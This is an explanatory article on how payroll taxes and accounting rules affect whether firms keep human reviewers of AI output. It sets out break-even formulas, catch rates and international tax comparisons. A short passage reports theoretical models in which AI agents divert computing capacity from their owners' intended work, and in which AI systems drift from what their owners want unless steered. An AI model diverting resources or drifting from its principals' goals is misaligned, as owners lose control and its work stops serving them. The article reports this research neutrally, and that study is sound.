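# Do tax and accounting rules make it irrational to keep humans in the loop?

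## What does a firm weigh when it decides whether to keep a human reviewer?

Firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to read invoices, screen job applicants, write software and answer customers. AI systems make mistakes in all of these jobs, so a firm has to decide whether to pay a person to look for the mistakes before they do damage. Governments affect that decision, mostly unintentionally, by taxing wages and letting businesses deduct the price of computers from taxable income. Accounting standards determine whether spending reduces reported profit this year or in later years. Each of these rules can change what a human check costs compared with the alternatives. The choice a firm would face without taxes is the baseline for judging whether that change is ever large enough to matter.

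### Who counts as a reviewer

A human in the loop is a person who checks or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect. Under full autonomy, the output takes effect unchecked. Meaningful oversight also requires the person checking to have the time, skill, information and authority to find errors and stop them.

The law makes a similar distinction. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision may still count as solely automated if a clerk approves everything unread. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, takes the same view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions, and warns that simply adding a person does not do that.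 *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things the reviewer needs: the power to avert the harm, knowledge of when and how to do it, control over their own actions, and the wish to do it. Paying someone to review decisions does not guarantee any of these.

Some human checking of AI is normal today. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84 percent of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its output, 67 percent reported a significant amount, and 2 percent reported none. The AI developer Anthropic studied agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 73 percent of the actions on the company's public programming interface appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Neither figure measures how good the checking is. Anthropic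 also found that experienced users of its coding agent approve actions automatically in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users, but interrupt the agent more often. Experienced users still supervise, but most actions go ahead unless they step in.

### Four ways to get the work done

A firm can handle supplier invoices in several ways. A clerk can read each invoice and enter the payment (person alone). An AI system can read the invoice, with a clerk checking the result before the payment goes out (AI plus reviewer). A second AI system can do that check instead (AI plus AI checker). Or the first system can read and pay the invoice with no check (AI alone).

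Replacing a person working alone with an AI and a human reviewer saves money only if checking the work is much quicker than doing it. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, emphasises this ratio of checking time to doing time. Extracting fields from documents saves money even if a person reviews every output. If entering an invoice takes ten minutes and checking one takes four, the firm saves six minutes of pay, less the cost of the AI. Judgement-heavy work saves little because the reviewer has to redo nearly all the thinking, as when a loan officer must reread the whole file to know whether the AI's recommendation is sound.

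One reason a firm may keep people rather than rely on AI alone is that the last few points of accuracy are expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm choosing how accurate an AI system to pay for, using cost data from computer vision. Good accuracy was fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy could cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest arrangement was often to buy a less accurate system and leave the remaining work to people. These people complete the work rather than only inspect it, so their case is similar to a reviewer's but not the same. In the model, the balance shifts towards more automation when many firms share one AI service and split its development cost.

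The AI checker is the newest option, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, in its own trial, its automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that an AI system checking another may share its blind spots and so agree with its wrong answers.

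### The tax and accounting terms

A firm reports its spending on its tax return, which determines how much tax it owes, and in its financial accounts, which show investors how much profit it made. The same purchase can appear quite differently in each.

A deduction is a cost that the firm subtracts from its income before working out income tax. A firm that takes in $100,000 and pays a reviewer $45,000 owes tax on the remaining $55,000.

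Depreciation spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over several years, so a $10,000 server might bring a deduction of $2,000 a year for five years. Under immediate write-off, the firm deducts the whole $10,000 in the year it buys the server. The total deduction is the same, but the tax saving comes sooner, and money now is worth more than money later. In January 2026, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued guidance on the now permanent 100 percent first-year deduction for eligible property that a business acquires after January 19, 2025 (IRS, 2026). For most property that firms put to use in 2025 before that date, the IRS gives the figure as 40 percent.

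Payroll tax is charged on wages and paid by the employer, the worker or both. At an illustrative rate of 10 percent, an employer's payroll tax adds $4.50 to the cost of an hour's work paid at $45.

When a firm capitalises spending, it records the amount as an asset and charges it against profit over later years. A firm that capitalises $50,000 of software development over five years reports a cost of $10,000 a year. If it spends the $50,000 on reviewers' pay instead, the whole sum normally comes off this year's reported profit.

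### Which tax bears on which choice

A tax or accounting rule can strongly affect one of the firm's choices and have no effect on another. People often obscure this difference by grouping the rules together as tax breaks for automation.

| The firm's choice | Employer payroll tax | Faster write-off of AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone or AI plus reviewer | Favours AI plus reviewer, which uses fewer paid hours | Favours AI plus reviewer |
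| AI plus reviewer or AI alone | Favours AI alone | No direct effect |
| Human reviewer or AI checker | Favours the AI checker | Favours the AI checker |
| AI checker or AI alone | No direct effect | Favours the AI checker, slightly |

The second row matters most for human oversight. Suppose the AI costs $1.00 per invoice and a tax break on hardware brings that down to $0.90. AI alone and AI with a reviewer both become ten cents cheaper, so the difference between them is still the cost of the reviewer. Payroll tax does affect that difference, because only the option with a reviewer includes a wage.

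The tax break on hardware can still affect the reviewer indirectly. Cheaper computing may lead the firm to buy a more accurate system, as in the model of Li and colleagues, and a more accurate system leaves a reviewer fewer errors to find. But if the tax break moves a job from a person working alone to AI plus a reviewer, it creates a reviewing post, though it probably removes more hours of work than it adds.

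### The decision rule

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sets out when a firm should have a person review a document that an AI system has read. Review is worthwhile if its cost, plus the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses, is less than the expected loss from accepting the output unchecked. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data.

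Let p be the AI's error rate, L the loss from an error that gets through, and d the catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds. Without review, the firm expects to lose p × L on each case. With review it still loses p × (1 − d) × L, and it pays for the review as well. Subtracting one from the other, the firm should review a case if

p × d × L > w × (1 + t) × m + the cost of delay

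where w is the reviewer's hourly pay, t the employer's payroll tax rate and m the hours each review takes. Delay belongs there because a payment waiting in a queue can cost the firm something even when it is correct.

This example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out tax and delay for now. A reviewer earns $45 an hour and spends 4 minutes on each case, so a review costs $3.00. The AI gets 2 percent of cases wrong, the reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors, and each error that gets through costs $400. A review therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × $400, or $4.80. That is $1.80 more than it costs, so the firm keeps the reviewer. The review would break even at an AI error rate of $3.00 ÷ (0.60 × $400), or 1.25 percent.

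The illustrative 10 percent payroll tax raises the cost of a review to $3.30 and the break-even error rate to 1.375 percent. If the AI system has a 2 percent error rate, the firm still keeps the reviewer, and would do so until the tax reached 60 percent. If the error rate is 1.3 percent, the firm drops the reviewer because the review is worth $3.12, which covers its cost only without the tax. A modest tax therefore changes the decision only for work that is already close to break-even. The amount of such work is an empirical question, and it changes as models improve and make fewer errors.

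The catch rate is the most doubtful number in the formula. If it were 30 percent instead of 60, the review would be worth $2.40, which is less than it costs before any tax. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested scores. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggested score was wrong, which is the kind of error a firm pays a reviewer to catch.

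The firm also does not fully control the catch rate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how much to hand to the AI and how hard to check it, and who loses less from a mistake than the employer does. In the model, a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can move a worker from careful checking to none, or from using AI to doing the job by hand. Even a worker who is neither lazy nor biased can make choices that are sensible for them but leave the employer with worse work, including in some cases where the AI has improved.

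Reviewers also sometimes change outputs that were already correct. Lonkar wants firms to count this harm, which the simple rule leaves out. It can be large because most of the outputs a reviewer sees are correct. If the reviewer in the example spoils one correct case in 200, at $400 each, the expected damage is $1.96 per case, which is more than the $1.80 gain.

Reviewers can vary how long they spend checking, although the formula assumes a fixed time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the paper's example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds ten hours of work later, so checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85 percent. Applying the same curve to the $400 example, and assuming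 repairs cost nothing, gives a best review time of about 3.9 minutes at a 2 percent error rate, close to the four minutes assumed. The error rate below which the firm should stop checking altogether also falls, from 1.25 percent to about 0.8 percent. Between those two rates, a very brief review saves slightly more than it costs.

All of this assumes that the firm knows the error rate, but it usually has to estimate it. Lijo calculates that a firm would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent. The same formula gives 239 drafts for the 1.25 percent threshold. The firm needs a more thorough audit than ordinary review to get this evidence, because a reviewer who misses 40 percent of errors will pass many bad drafts as clean.

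A wrong belief about the error rate is harmful and hard to notice. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. The work also went faster, so a manager who measured only speed would see an improvement. The experiment used a single AI model, and Lijo does not claim that it describes people.

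A firm can decide separately for each case or type of case, since error rates and losses differ between a $50 invoice and a $50,000 one. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) similarly asks for oversight in proportion to risk, with lighter checks where less is at stake. Some laws require human review even when the firm's own calculation favors dropping it.

### When the firm's answer is the wrong one for everybody else

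Dropping a reviewer is rational for the firm if it lowers the firm's own expected costs. Whether it is good for society depends on how it affects everyone, including people who had no part in the decision. Economists call a harm or benefit to others that the decider does not count an externality. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), identifies one in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which notes that when automated decisions go wrong, the harm often falls on the people affected, through delays, stress or unfair treatment, and not on the organisation that deployed the system.

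In the example, at an error rate of 1 percent, the review saves the firm $2.40 and costs $3.00, so the firm drops it. If each error also costs a supplier $200 in late wages and bank charges, the review is worth $3.60 in total, and society would be better off keeping it. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers can make the firm bear part of the $200. The larger that part, the closer the review's value to the firm comes to its value to society.

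Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to grow. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls much faster than the cost of verifying the result, until firms find it profitable to deploy unchecked systems whose risks fall on others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) adds a danger that would never appear in one firm's figures. In its model, AI agents divert some computing capacity from the work their owners intended, and the more they divert in total, the more likely an economy-wide loss becomes. Each firm takes that likelihood as given and ignores its own small contribution to it. If every firm spends more on verification and changes nothing else, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which removes part of the benefit, so Pinter does not conclude that more checking is always better. Moving money from AI capacity into verification can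 do more good if firms do it together. Both models are theoretical and don't establish how large the gap is in practice.

Payroll tax can create a gap between the firm's interest and society's even when no outsider gets hurt. At a 1.3 percent error rate, the firm in the example gives up a review worth $3.12, although the reviewer's time costs only $3.00 in pay, because of a tax that goes to the treasury. Whether society loses depends on what the reviewer does next. If the reviewer moves to another job under the same tax, nothing is wasted, because the new employer would have to value those four minutes at about $3.30 to pay for them. If the reviewer would otherwise be out of work, the tax has probably prevented a worthwhile review.

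## Would human review be losing ground to AI without any taxes?

A modest tax matters only for work where human review is close to break-even. How much work that is depends on how fast AI improves, how well people check it, and how much it costs to have a second AI system check it instead. Given these factors, several economists expect human review to lose ground even if wages were untaxed. Their case is good for routine work where errors cost little, but much weaker where a single error is very expensive.

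### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues make the broadest argument. Their model ranks every task in the economy by how hard it is to automate and assigns each task two costs.

In the model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, which includes reusable knowledge such as training data. A firm automates a task when this cost falls below the wage it would otherwise pay. If firms can profitably automate 40 percent of tasks today, doubling the computing power raises that share to 80 percent, and a little more raises it to 100 percent.

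The cost to check a task is

reviewer's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ reviewer's experience

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to show. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. But if an expert with twice the experience earns more than twice as much, hiring that expert makes the check more expensive. The firm checks a task when the cost is within its budget for checking. The formula for the cost of checking doesn't include computing power, so cheaper computing expands what AI can do without expanding what people can check.

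Crossing the two costs gives four zones.

| | Cheap enough to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap enough to automate | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work unchecked |
| Too expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that nobody can affordably check |

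As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those in the right-hand column land in the runaway risk zone.

The checking formula is an odd fit for ordinary office work. An employer pays a clerk for the four minutes spent reading an invoice, but not for the two months before a supplier notices a mistake. Catalini and colleagues count the wait because somebody is responsible for the outcome throughout. That is reasonable for a fund manager, but it makes any work whose errors surface slowly expensive to check by definition. Checking the invoice still costs about $3.00, and the only reason in the model to expect that to rise is that reviewers lose experience.

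### Why the authors call human review unstable

In the model, experience declines at a steady rate, and people replace it only by doing the work or by training on simulated cases. If AI does half of the routine work and nobody adds training, the stock of experience eventually halves. If wages stay the same, the cost of checking every task then doubles. The paper calls this the missing junior loop.

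Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline came mainly in occupations where AI mostly replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted people. This is consistent with AI reducing the number of junior workers, but we can't tell from it whether a shortage of juniors now will mean worse reviewers in ten years.

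Reviewers may also help replace themselves. When an expert corrects an AI system's output, the correction can become training data that makes similar cases easier to automate. An expert who refuses to share this knowledge gains little, because a competitor will probably sell something similar. The authors call this the codifier's curse and treat it as an extension of their core model.

Firms then run the AI unchecked wherever that is profitable, which includes the whole runaway risk zone. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini told Murray that calls to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to withstand competitive pressure.

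The paper derives some of this and assumes the rest. Four results follow from the equations:

- More computing power eventually makes every task cheap enough to automate, while human experience limits how many tasks people can afford to check.
- Less practice leads to less experience, and so to costlier checks.
- AI systems drift away from what their owners want unless people keep putting effort into steering them.
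- Bigger checking budgets, more training, or tools that expose errors sooner all enlarge the share of work that people can check.

The paper takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that people practise less as AI spreads, and the claim that human review is unstable depends mostly on this assumption. A profession that kept its juniors practising would escape the decline, as the paper's simulations of extra training illustrate. The paper further assumes that an AI checker shares enough of the blind spots of the AI it checks to make drift far worse. Recent tests of AI checkers offer some evidence on this last assumption.

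### Paying someone to look for rare errors

A firm that can afford a reviewer still has to get the reviewer to pay attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). Yin, Su and Li treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case and prove a more general one in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

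Suppose the firm can see only whether the final output was correct, not whether the reviewer read the case, so it pays a reward for correct outputs. Reading raises the chance of earning the reward only by the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches. As errors become rarer, that gain shrinks, so the reward has to grow to make reading worthwhile. The firm also has to pay it on almost every case, because nearly all outputs are correct whether or not the reviewer reads them.

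Suppose the extra effort of reading properly, compared with approving unread, costs the reviewer the equivalent of $1.00. As in the earlier example, reading catches 60 percent of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $400.

| AI error rate | How much reading raises the chance of the reward | Reward needed per correct output | Average pay per case | What the review saves the firm |
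|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 percentage points | $16.67 | $16.00 | $24.00 |
| 2% | 1.2 percentage points | $83.33 | $82.67 | $4.80 |
| 1% | 0.6 percentage points | $166.67 | $166.00 | $2.40 |

The scheme is worth its cost at a 10 percent error rate, but at 2 percent it costs about 17 times what it saves. It breaks even at roughly 8 percent, compared with 1.25 percent for a $3.00 reviewer whom the firm can trust to stay attentive.

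According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a firm might rationally delay adopting better AI, let the AI run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

This result depends heavily on how the firm can pay. In the model of Yin and colleagues, pay cannot fall below zero, so the firm cannot fine a reviewer. If it could, a fine of $83.33 for each wrong output would create the same incentive at a 2 percent error rate, and an attentive reviewer would pay it on fewer than one case in 100. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine. More elaborate rewards might also be cheaper. For simple rewards, the minimum pay rises in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate, so it grows tenfold as errors fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. For the widest class of rules based on accuracy, the proven minimum still rises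 without limit as errors approach zero, but only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate, so it doubles over the same range if the reviewer is indifferent to risk.

Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors as a solution. If the firm puts a known mistake into 5 percent of cases and pays $33.33 for each one the reviewer finds, reading properly earns the reviewer an average of $1.00 per case, however rare the AI's own errors are. With $3.00 of ordinary pay, an attentive review then costs about $4.00, still less than the $4.80 it saves at a 2 percent error rate. The firm also has to produce the planted errors and make them hard to tell from real ones. Even without counting that work, the bonus in this example adds more than three times as much to the cost of a review as a 10 percent payroll tax would.

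### How many errors people find

Doubts about human checkers are older than today's AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people overuse imperfect automated aids. It also cites a 2023 study by Bernstein and colleagues in which wrong AI outputs misled radiologists who would otherwise have decided correctly. In another 2023 experiment with radiologists, described by Li and colleagues, AI predictions did not always improve diagnoses. Firms still use human reviewers, though they have replaced the AI systems of that period.

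These failures may occur because people judge AI by human standards. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people expect AI to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. A reviewer who expects this will look for errors where a person would make them, rather than where the AI does.

Newer studies report catch rates or close equivalents. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors. They seldom revised their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem in the AI's.

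With a catch rate of 44 percent, human review in the worked example would save little more than it costs. At a 2 percent error rate, it would save $3.52 per case. If each false alarm took another four minutes to sort out, the average cost would rise from $3.00 to $3.29, leaving a gain of 23 cents. A 10 percent payroll tax would turn that gain into a loss.

The way a firm presents the AI's answer may matter as much as the reviewer's skill. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyzes 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Showing participants the AI's leading answers made them much more accurate on the items the AI had got right. On the items it had got wrong, their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they adopted wrong answers more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without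 seeing the AI's answers. The items were unusually hard, so they are a poor guide to how often reviewers of routine work would make mistakes, but firms often send cases like these to people.

Human review did better in a study of legal work. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to confirm that the claim meets a list of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. When they used the assistant, they caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some. Its advice still helped them overall, and on most requirements the person and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

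Qi and Wang offer a theoretical explanation for these mixed results. In their model, workers divide limited effort among projects based on how good they think the AI is. If they judge it accurately, a better AI improves the combined result. If they overrate it, they put in too little effort, and over some range a better AI makes the combined result worse. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. A firm that knows how often its AI is wrong can therefore raise its catch rate by telling reviewers.

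### How many errors AI checkers find

Human reviewers don't need a high catch rate to keep the job if the alternative is worse. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed.

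The systems' misses overlapped only partly, which counts against the assumption that AI checkers share their blind spots, so a firm could gain a lot by using several. However, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper, and this does look like a shared weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms. An AI checker may also find it easier to spot a planted error in a psychology paper than a mistake made by a similar AI system, which is the case that worries Catalini and colleagues.

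AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used papers from astrophysics and machine learning, the strongest systems found 57 to 73 percent of subtle planted errors. The weakest, built on models that anyone can download, found under 5 percent of even the blatant ones.

It can also be reasonable for a reviewer to check less and miss more errors. Lijo limited how many of the nine figures in a brief an AI reviewer could look up. It caught 32 percent of the defective briefs with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. If a lookup takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours of work, looking up all nine figures is worthwhile only when more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain an error. Below that rate, a busy person would be right to check fewer. If a lookup cost a hundredth as much, the threshold would fall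 to 0.045 percent, and checking every figure would nearly always be worthwhile. Cheap AI review can therefore catch more errors than a person by checking more figures, even if it is no better at each step.

### Where people may still be the cheaper choice

The main evidence against a steady retreat of human work is a computer vision study by Li and colleagues. They expect partial automation, in which people do the work the AI doesn't, to remain common even in the long run. In their figures, this depends on who pays to develop the AI. If each firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8 percent of the pay attached to vision tasks (8.4 percent through partial automation and 2.4 percent through full automation), and people keep the rest because development costs too much. If one system serves the whole economy, full automation is cheapest for 95.8 percent of that pay,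 and partial automation accounts for less than 4 percent.

The study treats the second case as an upper bound and sharing within an industry as more realistic in the near term. But even when firms share a system only within a narrowly defined industry, the automated share reaches 96.7 percent, and most of the partial systems they adopt do at least 90 percent of the task. Many firms now buy general-purpose AI from a handful of developers, which is closer to sharing a system than to building one alone. The study is therefore better evidence that small firms with unusual tasks will keep people than that firms in general will.

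Expensive errors are a stronger reason to keep a reviewer. If an error costs $20,000 instead of $400, a $3.00 review that catches 60 percent of errors breaks even at an AI error rate of 0.025 percent, or one case in 4,000. By the audit formula Lijo uses, a firm would have to check about 12,000 cases in a row without finding an error to be 95 percent confident that its AI's error rate was that low. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to keep paying experts where failure is costly to the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

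People can also find kinds of error that the AI cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It compares having staff review only the cases that the AI flags with having them continue ordinary review as well. If the AI flags 60 percent of the errors it is able to detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate when staff review only flagged cases, and 25 do when ordinary review continues. If it flags all of them, the numbers are 21 and 27. A gap remains because the AI cannot detect some types of error. The simulation relies on assumed success rates for the staff, but the same reason for a gap would apply to any AI checker that consistently misses certain types of error.

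### The gap before tax

AI prices have been falling quickly, and reviewers' pay has not. This affects human review less than it might seem, because only the price of an AI check competes with reviewers' pay.

Suppose an AI check costs 10 cents per case, again an illustrative figure, and a person's check costs $3.00. The gap is $2.90 before any tax. If the price of the AI check falls tenfold, the gap widens by 9 cents. A 10 percent payroll tax widens it by 30 cents, more than the 10 cents the firm would save if the AI check became free. When AI checks cost this little, further price cuts add little to the gap and a wage tax adds more, but most of the gap is the reviewer's pay.

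The firm can also use both checkers, in which case the human reviewer is worth the $3.00 only if catching errors the AI checker missed saves at least that much. With a 2 percent error rate and $400 errors, an AI checker that catches half of the errors leaves 1 percent of cases wrong. A person who finds 60 percent of those saves the firm $2.40 per case, so the firm drops the person even without taxes. It would also drop the person with any other AI checker that catches more than 37.5 percent of errors. If each error cost $20,000, the AI checker would have to catch more than 98.75 percent before the firm dropped the person.

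## How much do payroll taxes add to the cost of a human reviewer?

A US employer pays payroll taxes of 7.65 percent on most reviewers' wages, which raises the cost of the $3.00 review in the worked example to $3.23. Employers in much of Europe pay two to five times that rate. The firm may not bear the whole tax, though, because wages can be lower than they would be without it.

### The US charges

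Two federal taxes make up the 7.65 percent. According to the IRS's employer guide, *Publication 15*, the employer and the worker each pay 6.2 percent for Social Security, which funds retirement and disability benefits, and 1.45 percent for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. In 2026 the Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's pay. Blake reported in *Social Security change will see workers pay $484 more in 2027* (2026) that this ceiling will rise to $192,300 in 2027, while the rate stays the same. Medicare tax has no ceiling.

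A reviewer on $45 an hour earns $93,600 in a full-time year of 2,080 hours. That is well below the Social Security wage ceiling, so the employer owes 7.65 percent on all of it, or about $7,160. The worker's own 7.65 percent comes out of the $45 and doesn't directly add to the employer's costs, though it may affect the wage a reviewer will accept.

Because of the ceiling, the tax is a smaller share of pay for highly paid experts. For someone earning $300,000, the employer pays the maximum Social Security tax, which the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* puts at $11,439, plus $4,350 for Medicare, together 5.3 percent of pay. Once the expert's pay for the year passes the ceiling, the employer owes only the 1.45 percent Medicare tax on an extra hour of checking. Payroll tax therefore gives a hospital less reason to drop a senior radiologist's check than it gives an accounts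 department to drop a clerk's.

Unemployment insurance adds very little. Homebase's *Payroll Tax Rates 2026*, a guide for small businesses, gives the federal unemployment tax as 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. Most employers get a credit for paying state unemployment taxes, which lowers the federal rate to 0.6 percent, or $42 a year per worker. That is about a seventh of a cent for each of the 31,200 four-minute checks a full-time reviewer does in a year. The credit can shrink in states that owe the federal government money for past benefits, and California EDD, the state's employment department, warns employers that such a loan affects their projected 2026 rate. Without any credit, the tax would be about 1.3 cents per check. Employers also pay state unemployment taxes, which usually rise after layoffs and so slightly discourage a firm from dismissing its reviewers.

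### How much sooner review stops paying

With the 7.65 percent tax, a review costs $3.00 × 1.0765, or $3.23. Review saves $240 for every error the AI makes (60 percent of $400), so it breaks even at an AI error rate of about 1.35 percent ($3.23 ÷ $240), up from 1.25 percent without the tax. The tax changes the firm's decision only if the AI's error rate is between those two figures.

How long that lasts depends on how fast the AI improves. Suppose its errors halve every year. Starting from 2 percent, the error rate would reach 1.35 percent after about 209 days and 1.25 percent after about 248, so the tax would end the review about 39 days early. In general,

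time lost = time AI errors take to halve × log₂(1 + t)

where t is the employer's payroll tax rate. With a halving time of one year, log₂(1.0765) gives 0.106 years, or 39 days. The wage, the catch rate and the cost of an error all cancel out, so the result is the same for a $30 clerk as for an $80 lawyer. If errors halved every six months, the tax would cost the reviewer 19 days of work, and if they took three years to halve, nearly four months.

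The calculation assumes that the AI keeps improving. If its error rate stopped falling at 1.3 percent, the tax would lead the firm to end a review it would otherwise have kept indefinitely.

### Employers in other countries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, compares employer contributions for a single worker on the average wage. Its *Overview* of labour taxes in 2025 states them as a share of total labour cost, which is the wage plus the employer's contributions. Contributions equal to 20 percent of labour cost add 25 percent to the wage, because the employer pays $20 in contributions for every $80 in wages. The table converts the OECD's figures to percentages of the wage and applies them to the same $3.00 review, with AI errors halving every year.

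| | Employer contributions, share of labour cost | Added to the wage | Cost of the review | Break-even error rate | Review ends sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.0% | 0.0% | $3.00 | 1.25% | 0 days |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.7% | $3.02 | 1.26% | 4 days |
| United States | 7.5% | 8.1% | $3.24 | 1.35% | 41 days |
| United Kingdom | 12.0% | 13.6% | $3.41 | 1.42% | 67 days |
| OECD average | 13.5% | 15.6% | $3.47 | 1.45% | 76 days |
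| Sweden | 23.9% | 31.4% | $3.94 | 1.64% | 144 days |
| France | 26.7% | 36.4% | $4.09 | 1.71% | 164 days |

The US figure is a little above 7.65 percent, probably because it includes unemployment taxes. France has the highest employer contributions in the OECD, and even there payroll tax ends human review less than six months sooner.

Low employer contributions do not mean low taxes on work. Denmark takes almost nothing from employers, but its income tax takes 35.1 percent of labour cost. Its total labour tax wedge, the gap between what a worker costs and what the worker keeps, is 35.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent in the United States. Economists have long doubted that the burden of a tax depends only on who sends the money to the government. By that measure, a Danish reviewer would be nearly untaxed from the firm's point of view.

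### Who ends up paying

Tax incidence means who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends the money to the government. If employers would cut many jobs when labour costs more, but few workers would stop working when pay falls, then most of the tax comes out of wages. In the extreme case, all of it does, and a reviewer who would have earned $45.00 an hour without the tax earns $41.80 with it. The employer's 7.65 percent tax brings the hourly cost back to $45.00. The review still costs $3.00, so the tax has no effect on whether the firm keeps it.

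This is the standard textbook prediction, and the US Congressional Budget Office uses it in its official estimates. All the figures in the table instead assume that wages don't change.

Sweden provided an unusually clear test when it cut the employer payroll tax rate for young workers from about 31 percent to 21.3 percent in July 2007 and 15.5 percent in January 2009. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, compared workers just young enough to qualify with workers slightly too old. The younger group's wages did not rise relative to the older group's, even for new hires, contrary to the textbook prediction. Young workers became about 12 percent cheaper to employ, and their employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

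An earlier version of *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* attributed the job gains mainly to fewer people leaving or losing their jobs, and less to new hiring. The effect on retention is the one that matters for a firm deciding whether to keep a reviewer it already has.

Saez and colleagues also compared firms that employed many young people with firms that employed a moderate number. The firms with many young workers received an extra tax saving worth 2.4 percent of labour costs, and their average wages rose by 1.9 percent more. At these firms, even workers who were too old for the tax cut got raises of about 2.6 percent. The firms seem to have shared the money among all their staff, perhaps because paying a 25-year-old more than a 27-year-old for the same work would have caused resentment. So most of the tax cut may have gone to workers after all, though not specifically to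 the young workers it covered.

The two halves of the study imply quite different effects on human review. If the firm bears the whole US tax, review ends 39 days early. If wages absorb about four fifths of the tax, in line with the 1.9 percent out of 2.4, the cost of a review rises by only 1.6 percent and review ends about eight days early. Results from Swedish firms apply only roughly to an American tax, but they give an idea of how much the effect depends on who bears the tax.

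Until 2010, Finnish employers paid a contribution rate about 2 to 3 percentage points higher if their yearly depreciation exceeded €50,500 and was large relative to their wage bill. The higher rate applied to everyone in a firm, so fairness between age groups could not keep wages from changing. Benzarti and Harju's *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production* compares firms on either side of the threshold. It excludes firms right around the threshold, since some had adjusted their depreciation to stay below it, and checks that the differences disappeared after the government abolished the rule.

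The higher rate had no effect on what employees earned. Firms employed fewer people instead, and the losses fell mainly on low-skilled workers and those doing routine tasks. An invoice checker is closer to that group than an auditor is. The VATT Institute for Economic Research's *Firm level payroll tax cuts may alleviate unemployment during economic downturns* describes a comparison of Finnish municipalities with and without regional payroll tax cuts, which also found larger employment effects among low-skilled workers.

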